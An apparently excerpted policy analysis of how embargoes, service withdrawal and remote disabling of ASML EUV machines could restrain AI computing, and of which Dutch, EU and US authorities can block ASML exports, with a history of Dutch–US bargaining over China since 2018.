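Suppose that fabs have 300 equally productive EUV machines and ASML normally adds 60 a year. After a two-year embargo, they have 300 machines instead of 420. Their production capacity is no lower than when the embargo began, but it is 29% lower than it would have been without the embargo.

The effect on AI computing capacity is smaller still, because each year's new chips add to those already in use. Suppose the world starts with 60 gigawatts of AI chips, and 300 machines add 35 gigawatts a year while also making other chips. Without an embargo, fabs average 330 machines in the first year and 390 in the second, and add 84 gigawatts over the two years. With the embargo, they add 70, which brings the total to 130 gigawatts instead of 144.

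| After two years | No embargo | Embargo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | 420 | 300 | −29% |
| AI chips made in the two years | 84 GW | 70 GW | −17% |
| Total stock of AI chips | 144 GW | 130 GW | −10% |

The stock more than doubles under the embargo.

The delay between delivering a machine and selling the chips it helps make would reduce the effect further. Chips from a new production line go on sale more than a year after the lithography machine is delivered, heise online reports, and can spend up to six months of that time in the fab. If every machine in the example takes a year to start work, and fabs are still installing another 60 when the embargo begins, those 60 come into use during the embargo. The gap in the stock after two years then shrinks from 14 gigawatts to 3.5, or about 2%.

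An embargo on new machines would be even weaker if it still allowed upgrades to existing ones. ASML sells faster light sources and other improvements for machines already in fabs. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from service and upgrades exceeded its forecast by about €400 million, largely because customers wanted more output. If upgrades made the 300 machines 20% faster, they would do the work of 360, and the embargo would lose half its effect on capacity.

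Chipmakers could also use more of their EUV capacity for AI chips. If AI takes up around 40% of that capacity, the rest goes to phones, laptops and other products. Patel doubts that much more can move to AI chips, though he also jokes that AI may price consumers out of the market. That would be more likely if fab capacity stopped growing. AI companies have more money to bid with than phone makers do, so an embargo meant to restrain AI might first make phones more expensive.

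In other respects, an embargo would have a larger effect than the example suggests. ASML intends to add 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, far more than 60 a year. An embargo over those two years would leave 300 machines instead of 495, or 39% fewer. The missing machines would also be faster than most of those already in use.

A longer embargo would eventually stop growth in AI computing. If AI chips last six years and fabs keep adding 35 gigawatts a year, the stock would level off after six years at 210 gigawatts, three and a half times the starting level, because retirements would then match new production. Refusing to supply new machines would therefore be a reasonable way to uphold a long-term ceiling on AI computing, but it would work too slowly to be a good response to a sudden breach.

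How quickly fabs recovered after the embargo would depend on whether ASML had kept building machines. If it had built and stored them, it could ship the 120 missing machines fairly quickly, and fabs would then need months to install them. If it had cut production and its suppliers had laid off staff, fabs might stay behind for years. Governments that wanted a reversible penalty would have to decide who would pay for the stored machines.

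### Withdrawing service and spare parts

An EUV machine needs constant maintenance. Tin from the plasma slowly dirties the mirror that collects the light, parts of the source wear out, and the optics and moving stages drift out of adjustment. ASML stations engineers near customers' fabs, for instance in Chandler, Arizona, to keep the machines running around the clock. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales, and more than that in the first nine months of 2026.

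About 95% of the systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, according to its *Strategic report*. ASML has supported many of them throughout, so their long life doesn't show that fabs could manage for long without the company. Nearly all the machines of its PAS 5500 family, which dates from the early 1990s, still work. ASML is redesigning obsolete electronics and replacing the knowledge of engineers who retire to keep these machines running until at least 2035. The PAS 5500 is also much simpler than an EUV scanner.

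How quickly output would fall depends on how often machines break down in ways that only ASML can fix. If a share $p$ of the working machines fails for good each month, the share still working after $t$ months is

$$(1-p)^t$$

If 2% of the machines stopped working each month, 78% would still work after a year, compared with 28% at a monthly rate of 10%. A rate of 3% would leave about 208 of 300 machines working after a year. That would reduce existing production, whereas an embargo on new machines only prevents growth. ASML and its largest customers may know the real rate, but outsiders can only guess.

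Two Chinese memory makers give some idea of what happens when foreign engineers leave, though neither had EUV machines. In October 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company preparing to mass-produce DRAM, on its export blacklist. American toolmakers pulled out their staff within days, and its plans for mass production collapsed within months. Yangtze Memory (YMTC) also lost its American toolmakers' support, after new US rules in October 2022, but it stayed in production and by early 2025 was selling more advanced chips than before.

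Jinhua was still trying to get a new production line to work, while YMTC had an established fab and experienced engineers. TSMC has these too, and its engineers helped make EUV work. However, YMTC could get some of the tools and parts it had lost from other Chinese or Japanese firms, while only ASML and its suppliers make the critical parts of an EUV machine. TSMC would probably cope well for a few weeks and then struggle as particular parts ran out. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader could not operate its fabs, because they depend on real-time contact with foreign suppliers for parts, materials and diagnosis. Liu had a clear reason to discourage an invasion, but the fabs do depend on those suppliers.

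A fab that expected a cut could stockpile parts, train its own repair teams and later strip broken machines to keep others running. ASML repairs an increasing number of parts close to its customers, so some repair workshops and stocks of parts are outside the Netherlands, where a host government might seize them. A public threat made months in advance would therefore lose part of its effect before anyone carried it out.

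Withdrawing service is also the quickest way to reduce Chinese fabs' current output, since they make their best AI chips on ASML's DUV machines. The MATCH Act would ban this servicing. DUV machines are simpler than EUV machines, so they should keep working longer without ASML.

If ASML's engineers returned after a few months, they could repair most of the machines, though each would need new parts and careful alignment before it could print saleable chips. They would find it harder to undo what the fab had done in the meantime, such as taking machines apart or switching to other suppliers. After even a short withdrawal, every customer would hold larger stocks, so a second one would take effect more slowly.

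### Disabling machines remotely

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to its unnamed sources, American officials had raised the danger with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines off remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion. ASML and TSMC declined to comment.

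The claim is plausible, because the machines run on ASML's software and need regular updates from the company. But Bloomberg did not explain the mechanism, so it is unclear whether an owner could keep a machine running by disconnecting it from the network. That would work if the machine stops only when it receives a command, but not if it needs periodic permission from ASML to run. The same connection might one day help inspectors verify how a fab uses its machines, which would give a country that plans to cheat another reason to disconnect them.

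A successful shutdown would immediately stop EUV printing on the affected machines. Fabs would still finish chips for some weeks, because wafers past their last EUV layer could continue through production. The remaining wafers, each needing up to 20 EUV exposures, would wait half-finished, and some would spoil. TSMC could still make older generations of chips on its DUV machines. Chinese fabs would not be affected, because they have no EUV machines and Bloomberg's report covered only those.

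ASML could presumably switch the machines back on, but restarting a fab after a sudden stop is slow even when nothing has broken. Contamination or damaged optics could make it slower. An invader or an impatient owner might also have tampered with the machines while they were off.

In the emergency plan Bloomberg described, TSMC was a willing partner, whereas here the same function would be used against TSMC, or against a Samsung fab in South Korea. Customers paid hundreds of millions of dollars for each machine on the understanding that it would work. If ASML disabled one in a political dispute, every other customer would demand a way to prevent a repeat, and governments would spend far more on alternatives to ASML. Europe's targets would know that it could probably make this threat only once.

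### What would continue without new machines

After a complete halt to chipmaking, the data centres of 2026 would keep running for years, losing capacity only as their chips wore out. If chips lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, one-sixth would wear out each year. But the stock has grown so fast that most AI chips are much newer than an even spread would imply, so the early losses would be smaller. A developer that needed more computing power to train a new model could also use chips that had been serving customers.

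Algorithms would keep improving too. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, after two years each chip could do the work of eight at the start, while the two-year embargo in the example reduces the stock of chips by a tenth. Progress would probably be slower under an embargo, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but even at half the pace the gain would be nearly threefold.

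Chip designers can also get more computing out of each wafer. Nvidia could rearrange a processor's circuits, use simpler arithmetic or connect chips more efficiently without any new lithography machines. A 40% improvement in computing per wafer would cancel the 29% loss of production capacity in the example. Designers have often achieved part of such gains by moving to a finer process. An embargo would make that harder, because fabs would have to take EUV machines away from existing products, but the gains from design alone would continue.

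## Who can block or permit an ASML export?

The Dutch trade minister decides whether an ASML machine may leave the EU. EU law largely determines which machines need a licence, but national governments issue the licences. The United States can also stop sales, because US export law covers some foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology, and every EUV machine contains a light source from San Diego.

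### From ASML's application to the minister's decision

Suppose TSMC orders an EUV machine for a fab in Taiwan. ASML applies to the Central Import and Export Office (CDIU), a branch of Dutch Customs in Groningen, for an export licence. If ASML doubts that the government will approve the export, it can submit a trial application before it has a signed contract.

The application identifies the machine, the buyer, the final user and the intended use. For machines on the Dutch national list, exporters fill in Dutch Customs' *Aanvraag Vergunning uitvoer geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*. They send the contract or a draft of it, promise to deliver only to the named user, and declare that they have not applied for the same sale in another EU country. TSMC has to sign an end-user statement declaring that it will use the machine only for civil purposes. Officials assess the risk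 of every application, and the end user is a key factor, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *What should I do if I have concerns about the end user*.

The CDIU handles export licence applications for EU and NATO countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland, and forwards all others to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *How can I obtain an export licence for strategic goods*. The ministry would therefore examine the application for TSMC's machine, or for one going to Samsung in South Korea or a fab in China. It can consult the intelligence services in sensitive cases.

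The CDIU approves or rejects licence applications on the ministry's behalf and has eight weeks to process each one. The minister for foreign trade, currently Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, is responsible for the decision. If he refuses, ASML can lodge an objection and then go to court. Under EU law he can also suspend or revoke a licence after granting it.

A global licence can cover several kinds of goods and several destinations, so ASML does not have to apply separately for every shipment. This suits a steady flow of spare parts. The minister could interrupt supplies to many fabs at once by revoking one such licence.

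### Which machines, parts and repairs need a licence?

Every EUV machine needs a licence to leave the EU, because the EU's common list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. DUV immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so that entry does not catch them. Another entry covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, which officials calculate with the formula for line width and a fixed value of $k_1$. For an immersion machine, the result depends on the value they choose:

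$$0.35 \times \frac{193}{1.35} \approx 50 \qquad\qquad 0.25 \times \frac{193}{1.35} \approx 36$$

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the international export-control group whose list the EU has traditionally copied, uses 0.35, so immersion machines can be exported without a licence. The Dutch government uses 0.25 and therefore requires a licence for them.

An immersion machine's overlay (alignment accuracy) determines whether it is on the Dutch list or the EU list. The current Dutch list, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), covers overlay values above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres. More accurate machines moved from the Dutch list to the EU list in November 2025. ASML's 1970i and 1980i are on the Dutch list, and its NXT:2000i and successors are on the EU list.

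| What ASML exports | Which list covers it | Licence to leave the EU? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | EU | Yes |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion machines | EU | Yes |
| 1970i and 1980i immersion machines | Dutch | Yes |
| Parts designed specially for a listed machine | Same list as the machine | Yes |
| Equipment that raises an immersion machine's output by 1% or more | Dutch | Yes |
| Repair work without listed parts, software or technology | Neither | Usually not |

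The entry on output lets the minister block upgrades as well as new immersion machines. Parts that only ASML can supply generally need a licence, while ordinary screws and cables do not.

Repair work is harder to control. ASML needs a licence to send customers the software or technology required to use its older immersion machines, and "use" includes maintenance. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) is also based on the Strategic Services Act, which regulates services connected with such goods. But the EU's rules on technical assistance mainly concern weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. An engineer in Taiwan who adjusts a machine using parts already in the fab would probably not need a separate licence. The Dutch government could therefore cut off special parts quickly, but might need a new rule to withdraw the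 engineers.

Export law lets the minister forbid a shipment but gives him no obvious power to order ASML to disable a machine in Taiwan, because a remote shutdown is not an export. The Netherlands also has emergency powers over companies. In September 2025 it used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to take control of major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, and it suspended the order seven weeks later. But the act is meant to keep goods available, so it is a poor basis for switching machines off.

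### What the EU decides

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) governs exports of goods with both civil and military uses. Annex I lists the goods that need a licence for export from any member state. The European Commission can update the list without a new law, though Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, can object. The updates must follow commitments that member states have accepted in export-control groups or by ratifying treaties. If member states ratified an AI restraint agreement, the Commission could add equipment that the agreement controlled in the same way.

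The exporter's home state, rather than the common list, determines who may buy. It decides on each application, and for ASML that state is normally the Netherlands. If the machine is in another member state when ASML applies, and is going to a country outside a small group of close partners, the Netherlands must consult the state where the machine is located, and that state's objection is binding. Member states also notify each other of refusals, which makes it harder for an exporter refused by one state to get a licence from another.

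Article 9 allows a member state to ban the export of goods that are not on the common list, or to require a licence for them, but only for reasons of human rights or public security, including the prevention of terrorism. A state could not use it to protect a national company from competitors. The Dutch controls on the 1970i and 1980i are based on this article. The Dutch government can also require a licence for a single unlisted shipment, for instance when it suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction, according to its *Do I need a licence to export dual-use goods*.

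These controls apply at the EU's outer border. Intel runs a fab with EUV machines at Leixlip in Ireland, so ASML can send a machine there without an export licence. For the same reason, Germany cannot ordinarily use export controls to stop Zeiss from sending mirrors to Veldhoven. If the Dutch government refused to let ASML supply American companies, it would need another legal basis to block deliveries to their fabs in the EU.

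### Could the Netherlands refuse an ally because of AI risk?

EU law does not prevent the Netherlands from blocking an ASML export. EUV machines are already on the EU's common control list, so the Netherlands does not need Article 9 to control them. Article 15 requires it to take account of all relevant considerations when it decides on an application, including its international obligations, its foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk of diversion. Exports to allies are not exempt.

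The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted public security broadly. In *Werner* (1995), a dispute over a German company's plan to export a furnace to Libya, it held that a serious disturbance of foreign relations can affect a member state's security. Under that interpretation, a credible danger that an AI system would help someone attack cities or release a pathogen should count as a matter of public security.

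The minister would need evidence that the extra machine adds to the danger. This is hard to show because TSMC also makes chips for phones and cars, and the company that trains a dangerous model may be a customer of TSMC's customer. The minister would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as making TSMC report who receives its AI chips, was not enough.

The minister's purpose also matters, because Dutch administrative law forbids an authority to use a power for any purpose other than the one for which it was granted. Refusing TSMC a machine because its chips supply a dangerous training programme is a security decision, but a refusal meant to push Washington into negotiations looks more like bargaining. The minister could reply that an AI agreement is itself a goal of Dutch security policy, and judges usually give governments wide discretion on such questions.

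A blanket refusal would nevertheless conflict with what the government has told parliament. Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026) records a Dutch MP's questions and the answers of the minister, Sjoerdsma, who derived three principles from the EU regulation: policy is neutral between countries, officials judge each application on its merits, and export control is not an export ban. ASML or TSMC could cite these principles in court. The government applies them flexibly, since it has never let an EUV machine go to China, but it would find it hard to present a sudden halt to all sales as a series of individual assessments.

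Exports to the United States and Japan are also harder to block. An EU general authorisation, EU001, covers most listed goods for these and a few other close partners, and lithography machines do not appear to be among its exceptions. ASML may therefore not need an individual licence, in which case the authorities would have to withdraw the general authorisation before the minister could refuse one. Taiwan and South Korea are not on the EU001 list.

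World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also prohibit most export restrictions, with exceptions for essential security interests and for measures necessary to protect human life. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that a state cannot simply declare that the security exception applies. An ordinary disagreement over AI policy would hardly count as an emergency in international relations. But the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. The Dutch government would probably worry more about retaliation than about a WTO case.

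Friendly countries sometimes refuse to export important goods to each other. In March 2021 Italy, with the Commission's agreement, blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine to Australia under temporary EU rules. The EU acted because vaccines were scarce at home, and the Netherlands could not make that argument about EUV machines.

A ratified AI restraint agreement would make the legal case for blocking an export much stronger. Article 15 includes international obligations among its considerations, so the minister could refuse exports to a violator because the Netherlands had promised to do so. He would still have to show that the violation had occurred, but he would not have to show that his own view of AI risk justified an exception to normal trade.

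### What could Brussels do about foreign pressure?

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, lets the EU respond when a foreign state uses trade or investment to force a decision on the EU or one of its members. The Commission first investigates, normally for up to four months. The Council then has eight weeks, or ten in exceptional cases, to decide whether the state's conduct is coercion. That decision needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU must try to negotiate a settlement with the other state before the Commission adopts countermeasures, which a committee of national officials votes on.

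The possible countermeasures include tariffs, limits on public contracts, and export restrictions, which can cover goods already under export control. In principle, the EU could therefore stop ASML's shipments to a state that was coercing it, even if the Dutch government objected. The Netherlands has about 4% of the EU's population and could not block the vote alone.

The MATCH Act resembles the kind of pressure the EU wrote this instrument to counter, because it threatens allies with American controls if they do not adopt similar ones. But IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the bill gives allies 150 days. The instrument's normal timetable of four months and eight weeks takes nearly 180 days, before any negotiation or countermeasures. The EU would have to act faster than that or start before the 150 days began.

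A majority is not certain either, because it is easier for ministers to criticise a bill than to vote for a trade conflict. France and Ireland were among the countries that supported the Netherlands at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker* also reports that France did not want to rush into a position and that Poland urged the EU and the United States to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other.

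The Blocking Statute applies to European companies rather than the foreign state. It forbids them to comply with particular foreign laws, blocks recognition of court judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for their losses. The EU adopted it in 1996 against US laws on Cuba, Libya and Iran and used it again over Iran in 2018 (CNews, *Готовим меры против США*, 2026). The Commission can add another law to the statute's list unless Parliament or the Council objects.

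If the EU added the MATCH Act to its blocking statute, ASML could face penalties in Europe for obeying the act and in the United States for ignoring it. Many European companies left Iran after 2018 despite the statute because they could not risk losing the American market. In Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland, the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that judges must weigh the harm to a company before they force it to keep a contract. ASML depends on American suppliers and customers, so it would have a strong claim to an exemption. The statute also would not help ASML replace a light source if the US government blocked its export.

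Sjoerdsma has not committed to either instrument. He told parliament that EU law offers several ways to soften the effect of foreign laws, but declined to speculate about which the government might use (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)*, 2026).

The proposed Chips Act 2.0 serves a different purpose. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives its aims as a more competitive European chip industry and better preparation for shortages. The Commission wants companies to share supply-chain data, plans a crisis procedure by mid-2027, and gives the highest priority to an advanced fab that could start pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Parliament and the Council must both approve the act.

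The Commission treats dual-use export controls as a separate policy that the act should be consistent with. It also bases the proposal on the EU's powers over industry and the internal market, not foreign trade, so the act would be an odd place to transfer licensing powers. The act's effect on Europe's leverage would be indirect. The EU now depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, so a foreign government could respond to a Dutch refusal by withholding chips. A European fab would reduce that exposure, but not before the 2030s.

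### Should Brussels issue the licences?

One argument for a common licensing authority is that the Netherlands is easier to pressure than the EU. ECFR's *The power of control* (2023) describes how the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan that January. It warns that Washington will keep setting the terms of such deals unless Europeans define their own security interests together. A common authority could also spread the burden of retaliation. If China retaliated against Dutch companies for a decision made in Brussels, the other member states would find it harder to treat this as a Dutch problem.

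*Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures*, a legal essay in the journal European Papers, instead treats the Dutch controls announced in March 2023 as a success for "shared sovereignty", in which the EU and its members each use their own powers. Under this approach, member states should inform the Commission and coordinate with each other, but the EU would not need to change its treaties.

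The Netherlands introduced those controls at Washington's request, so the example shows that a member state can act quickly, but not that it can resist pressure. ECFR's argument also has a gap, because a joint decision gives Washington or Beijing more governments to lobby, and some of those governments have more to lose from a trade dispute than from a bad compromise over ASML.

National governments also have practical reasons to keep control of export licensing. Their intelligence services hold much of the information about buyers, and governments may not want to share it with 26 other governments. The EU treaty leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. Parliament and the Council could probably still move some licensing to Brussels by amending the Dual-Use Regulation, since trade policy is an EU power, but governments would dispute how far that power extends.

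A common policy would be most useful if Europe tried to use ASML as leverage in negotiations, because the other side would look for divisions within Europe. It would matter less if a treaty already specified when to refuse a licence. The EU could then agree on common criteria and leave the Dutch authorities to apply them.

### When does an EUV machine contain too many American parts?

The de minimis rule brings a foreign product under US export law once its controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. American parts count only if they would need a US licence to go to the same destination on their own:

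$$\text{US share} = \frac{\text{value of controlled American parts}}{\text{value of the whole machine}}$$

If an EUV machine costs €240 million and contains €40 million worth of controlled American parts, the US share is about 17%.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Does US law cover this machine? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Most destinations | No |
| 10% | A few embargoed countries, such as Iran | Yes |
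| 0% | Particular goods and destinations chosen by the US Department of Commerce | Yes |

The assumed share is realistic. In January 2020 Reuters reported that a Commerce Department audit had found that ASML's EUV machine had less than 25% American content. The ordinary rule therefore gave Washington no power over a sale from the Netherlands to China.

ASML could avoid US control under a 25% threshold by replacing some of its American parts, but under a zero threshold it would have to replace every controlled part. The United States applied a zero threshold to the 1970i and 1980i in October 2023, on the grounds that they contained some American components. For almost a year ASML faced two sets of controls and had trouble obtaining licences in both countries, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. The Netherlands ended the overlap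 in September 2024 by introducing matching controls.

The US Commerce Department can lower the 25% threshold by changing its regulations, without a new law from Congress, so ASML cannot rely on that figure when it plans sales years ahead.

### When does American technology bring the machine under US law?

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) applies to products made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that relies on them, when they are going to a destination or user that the rule covers. The value of the parts doesn't matter. The rule has several versions for different products and buyers, including one for chipmaking equipment that Commerce added in December 2024.

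Under that version, the equipment can qualify just by containing a chip from a plant that uses the relevant American technology. An EUV machine contains many chips, and almost every chip plant uses American tools, so the machine would very probably meet the product test even if ASML stopped buying parts directly from the United States.

Whether the 2024 rule applies depends on where the machine is going and where it comes from. The rule covers sales to China but not to Taiwan, so it would not apply to TSMC's machine. Commerce also exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with suitable controls, so the rule would not cover an EUV machine shipped from Veldhoven to Shanghai, although an older version for sensitive technology might.

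Washington could change either condition. If it removed the exemption, ASML would need an American licence as well as a Dutch one to sell the machine in China. If Commerce added Taiwan to the destinations the rule covers, ASML would need an American licence to supply TSMC. That would be an extraordinary step against a partner, but the rule's design would allow it.

The United States can fine ASML for a prohibited export, prosecute employees who come within its reach, or cut the company off from American goods and technology, but it cannot physically stop a shipment in Veldhoven. Because ASML has thousands of American employees and suppliers, these penalties are usually enough to make it comply.

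### Where does the American claim come from?

The US government paid for much of the early research on EUV. Intel, Motorola and AMD founded the consortium EUV LLC, which put roughly $250 million into work at the Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories. ASML later joined the consortium. The Department of Energy owned the laboratories, so it had a say in who could use the results.

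American law favoured companies that would manufacture in the United States. Some officials and members of Congress opposed giving foreign competitors access to publicly funded research, and Nikon did not get in. The department let ASML join in 1999 after it committed to doing research and manufacturing in the United States. ASML strengthened its position in 2001 by buying Silicon Valley Group, an American lithography company, after a US national security review.

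The Energy Department's licence gave ASML access to the technology but is a weak basis for controlling a sale today, though commentators often treat it as the source of Washington's veto. Patents generally last 20 years from filing, so those from the late 1990s have expired, and US export rules do not cover information in published patents. Unless the licence has other terms that are still in force, the United States could not use it to block the sale of a machine in 2026.

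The San Diego factory, which ASML also acquired with American approval, matters much more. Each light source it sends to Veldhoven is an ordinary export from the United States, so the Commerce Department can require a licence and refuse to grant it without claiming authority over Dutch goods. European governments can hardly deny that the United States may control exports from California, though they may object to the FDPR as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

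ASML could move this production to Europe, but it would need to transfer know-how as well as equipment, and the US government controls exports of both. Even if the US government did not interfere, ASML would have to build a new factory and train its staff while customers were already waiting for machines.

### Can either government make the other allow a sale?

The Netherlands and the United States can each block ASML's sales, but neither can legally force the other to permit one. No American agency can issue a Dutch licence for TSMC's machine if the Dutch minister refuses it, and EU law cannot compel the US Commerce Department to release the light source if the department stops it at the border.

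The Netherlands already requires a licence for TSMC's machine, so the minister can block the sale by refusing one. The United States does not generally require a licence for that sale, so to block it, Washington would have to change its rules or withhold the light source. The location of the fab also matters.

| EUV machine for | How the Netherlands can stop it | How the United States can stop it |
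| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC in Taiwan | Refuse the licence | Withhold the light source or extend its rules |
| Intel in Arizona | Withdraw the general authorisation, then refuse a licence | Withhold the light source |
| Intel in Ireland | No ordinary export power | Withhold the light source or extend its rules |

The United States also has less power to block an export once the parts have reached Veldhoven. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered Dresser France, an American company's subsidiary, to deliver its compressors anyway. That September, a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, also American-owned, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the US embargo. Washington cut off several European companies from American technology, but lifted the pipeline controls in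 November.

A European government might similarly order ASML to deliver a finished machine against Washington's wishes, but ASML might then receive no more light sources from San Diego. EUV production depends on a continuous supply of them, whereas the compressors had no such dependence on San Diego. The precedent suggests that Europe could defy the United States over a few machines, but not over years of output.

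The US government cannot easily get around a Dutch refusal to permit an export. It might keep existing machines running by seizing ASML's spare parts in the United States, but that would not give it new machines, which ASML assembles in Veldhoven with German optics.

Washington could respond to a Dutch refusal by withholding light sources, raising tariffs on European goods or restricting the supply of AI chips to Europe. Withholding light sources would be self-defeating if Washington wanted more machines, since ASML could not finish a machine without one. Tariffs or chip restrictions would put pressure on the Dutch government while leaving ASML able to deliver as soon as the government gave in.

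Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that American officials had told ASML of their concern that China might have obtained EUV technology. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), Sjoerdsma replied that Dutch authorities decide on enforcement under Dutch law, using objective facts and their own risk assessment, and that they saw no reason to act at that point. He also agreed with the MP that foreign pressure must not steer export controls. That describes the legal position accurately, but a minister can decide independently and still be influenced by the harm a refusal would bring.

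Because the Netherlands and the United States can each veto an export, it is easier to threaten to withhold machines than to promise to supply them. The Netherlands can withhold a machine from Taiwan on its own. But if it promised Taiwan ten machines a year for joining an AI restraint agreement, the United States could stop the deliveries by withholding the light sources. Likewise, if Washington promised EUV machines to an ally, the Dutch minister could refuse the licences. An agreement that guaranteed a supply of machines would therefore need commitments from both governments.

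## What has Dutch bargaining over ASML achieved since 2018?

Dutch governments have slowed American demands over ASML and kept the power to issue their own licences, but they have accepted most of the limits Washington wanted on new machines for China. When Congress took up the MATCH Act, they had not agreed to stop servicing the machines already in China. All of these disputes concerned China, and there is no public sign that the Netherlands ever threatened to withhold machines from the United States or its allies.

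| Episode | What Washington wanted | What the Netherlands conceded | What it gained or delayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV licence, 2018–19 | No EUV machine for China | Let ASML's licence lapse | Roughly a year's delay |
| Deal of January 2023 | Limits on the best immersion machines | A licence requirement, published in June 2023 | Controls on American toolmakers first, and a year of further sales |
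| US zero threshold, October 2023 | No older immersion machines for advanced Chinese fabs | Nothing, as Washington acted alone | Someone else to blame |
| Dutch alignment, September 2024 | The same limit in Dutch law | A licence requirement for the 1970i and 1980i | Licensing decisions back from Washington |
| US rules of December 2024 | Wider control of foreign-made tools | Kept its own controls in line | An exemption for machines shipped from the Netherlands |
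| MATCH Act, 2026 | An end to immersion sales and most servicing | Nothing by 4 December | Possibly a milder rule on servicing |

### The EUV licence that lapsed

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, reportedly to SMIC for about $150 million. The United States could not block the sale under its ordinary de minimis rule, so American officials had to persuade the Dutch to stop it.

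Reuters reported in January 2020 that Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, had lobbied the Dutch government, and that American officials had given Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence assessment of what China might do with ASML's technology when he visited the White House in July 2019. The Dutch government then chose not to renew ASML's export licence. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, presents this as a victory for American pressure and uses it to argue that President Trump can get what he wants from the Dutch without a new law.

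It is harder to tell whether Washington coerced the Netherlands or convinced it, because Dutch officials may have changed their minds after reading the intelligence assessment. Neither government has disclosed anything the Netherlands got in return. The Netherlands did avoid a formal refusal by letting the licence lapse quietly, which gave Beijing less to protest about. Withholding the licence then became a lasting policy.

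### The deal of January 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to do the same. In November Liesje Schreinemacher, then Dutch trade minister, said that Washington could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with Rutte in January 2023. By the end of that month Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had concluded an unpublished deal with the Dutch. The Netherlands published its controls in June, and from September ASML needed a licence to export its most accurate immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models.

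The best account of these talks is Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a 2026 study that draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials. It identifies two things the Netherlands might have gained.

One result was that American companies went first. The controls of October 2022 put American toolmakers, especially Lam Research, at a disadvantage. They also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese fabs manage without EUV. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, publicly called the American measures a "down payment" for allies who wanted Washington to share the cost. However, the United States would not have imposed the controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The Dutch probably had more influence on who acted first than on the content of the rules.

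The other gain was time. After the new Dutch rules took effect, the government licensed ASML to keep shipping the restricted machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales doubled from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, so revenue from China rose from about €3 billion to between €7 billion and €8 billion.

Much of that money had little to do with Dutch negotiating skill. ASML said at the time that it was filling old Chinese orders because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. The two governments had also agreed the timetable in advance, according to Dylan, and the number of machines surprised even Dutch officials. When the US government found out, it complained that the Netherlands had not kept to the deal, and in January 2024 the Dutch government revoked some of the licences early. Several former American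 officials told Dylan that they should have moved faster or pushed harder from the start.

### Washington acts alone, and the Netherlands follows

Nine months after the January deal, Washington went beyond it with the zero threshold of October 2023, which put the older 1970i and 1980i machines under American export control when they were bound for advanced Chinese fabs.

Under the rule, the Netherlands lost control over the sale of Dutch machines, which is hard to count as leverage. The outcome could still be read as a Dutch success, because Washington had waited most of a year before using a power it already had, and the Dutch government could tell Beijing that the United States had left it no choice. That excuse had some value to a country that feared Chinese retaliation.

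When the Netherlands adopted matching controls in September 2024, the US left the licensing to the Dutch, and ASML told its shareholders that it would apply for licenses from the Dutch government instead of the US government. The Netherlands had regained the power to decide on each sale by agreeing to control the machines that the US wanted controlled. This power had some value, since Dutch officials could still approve an older machine for a Chinese fab that makes car chips, and ASML kept selling large numbers of immersion machines to China.

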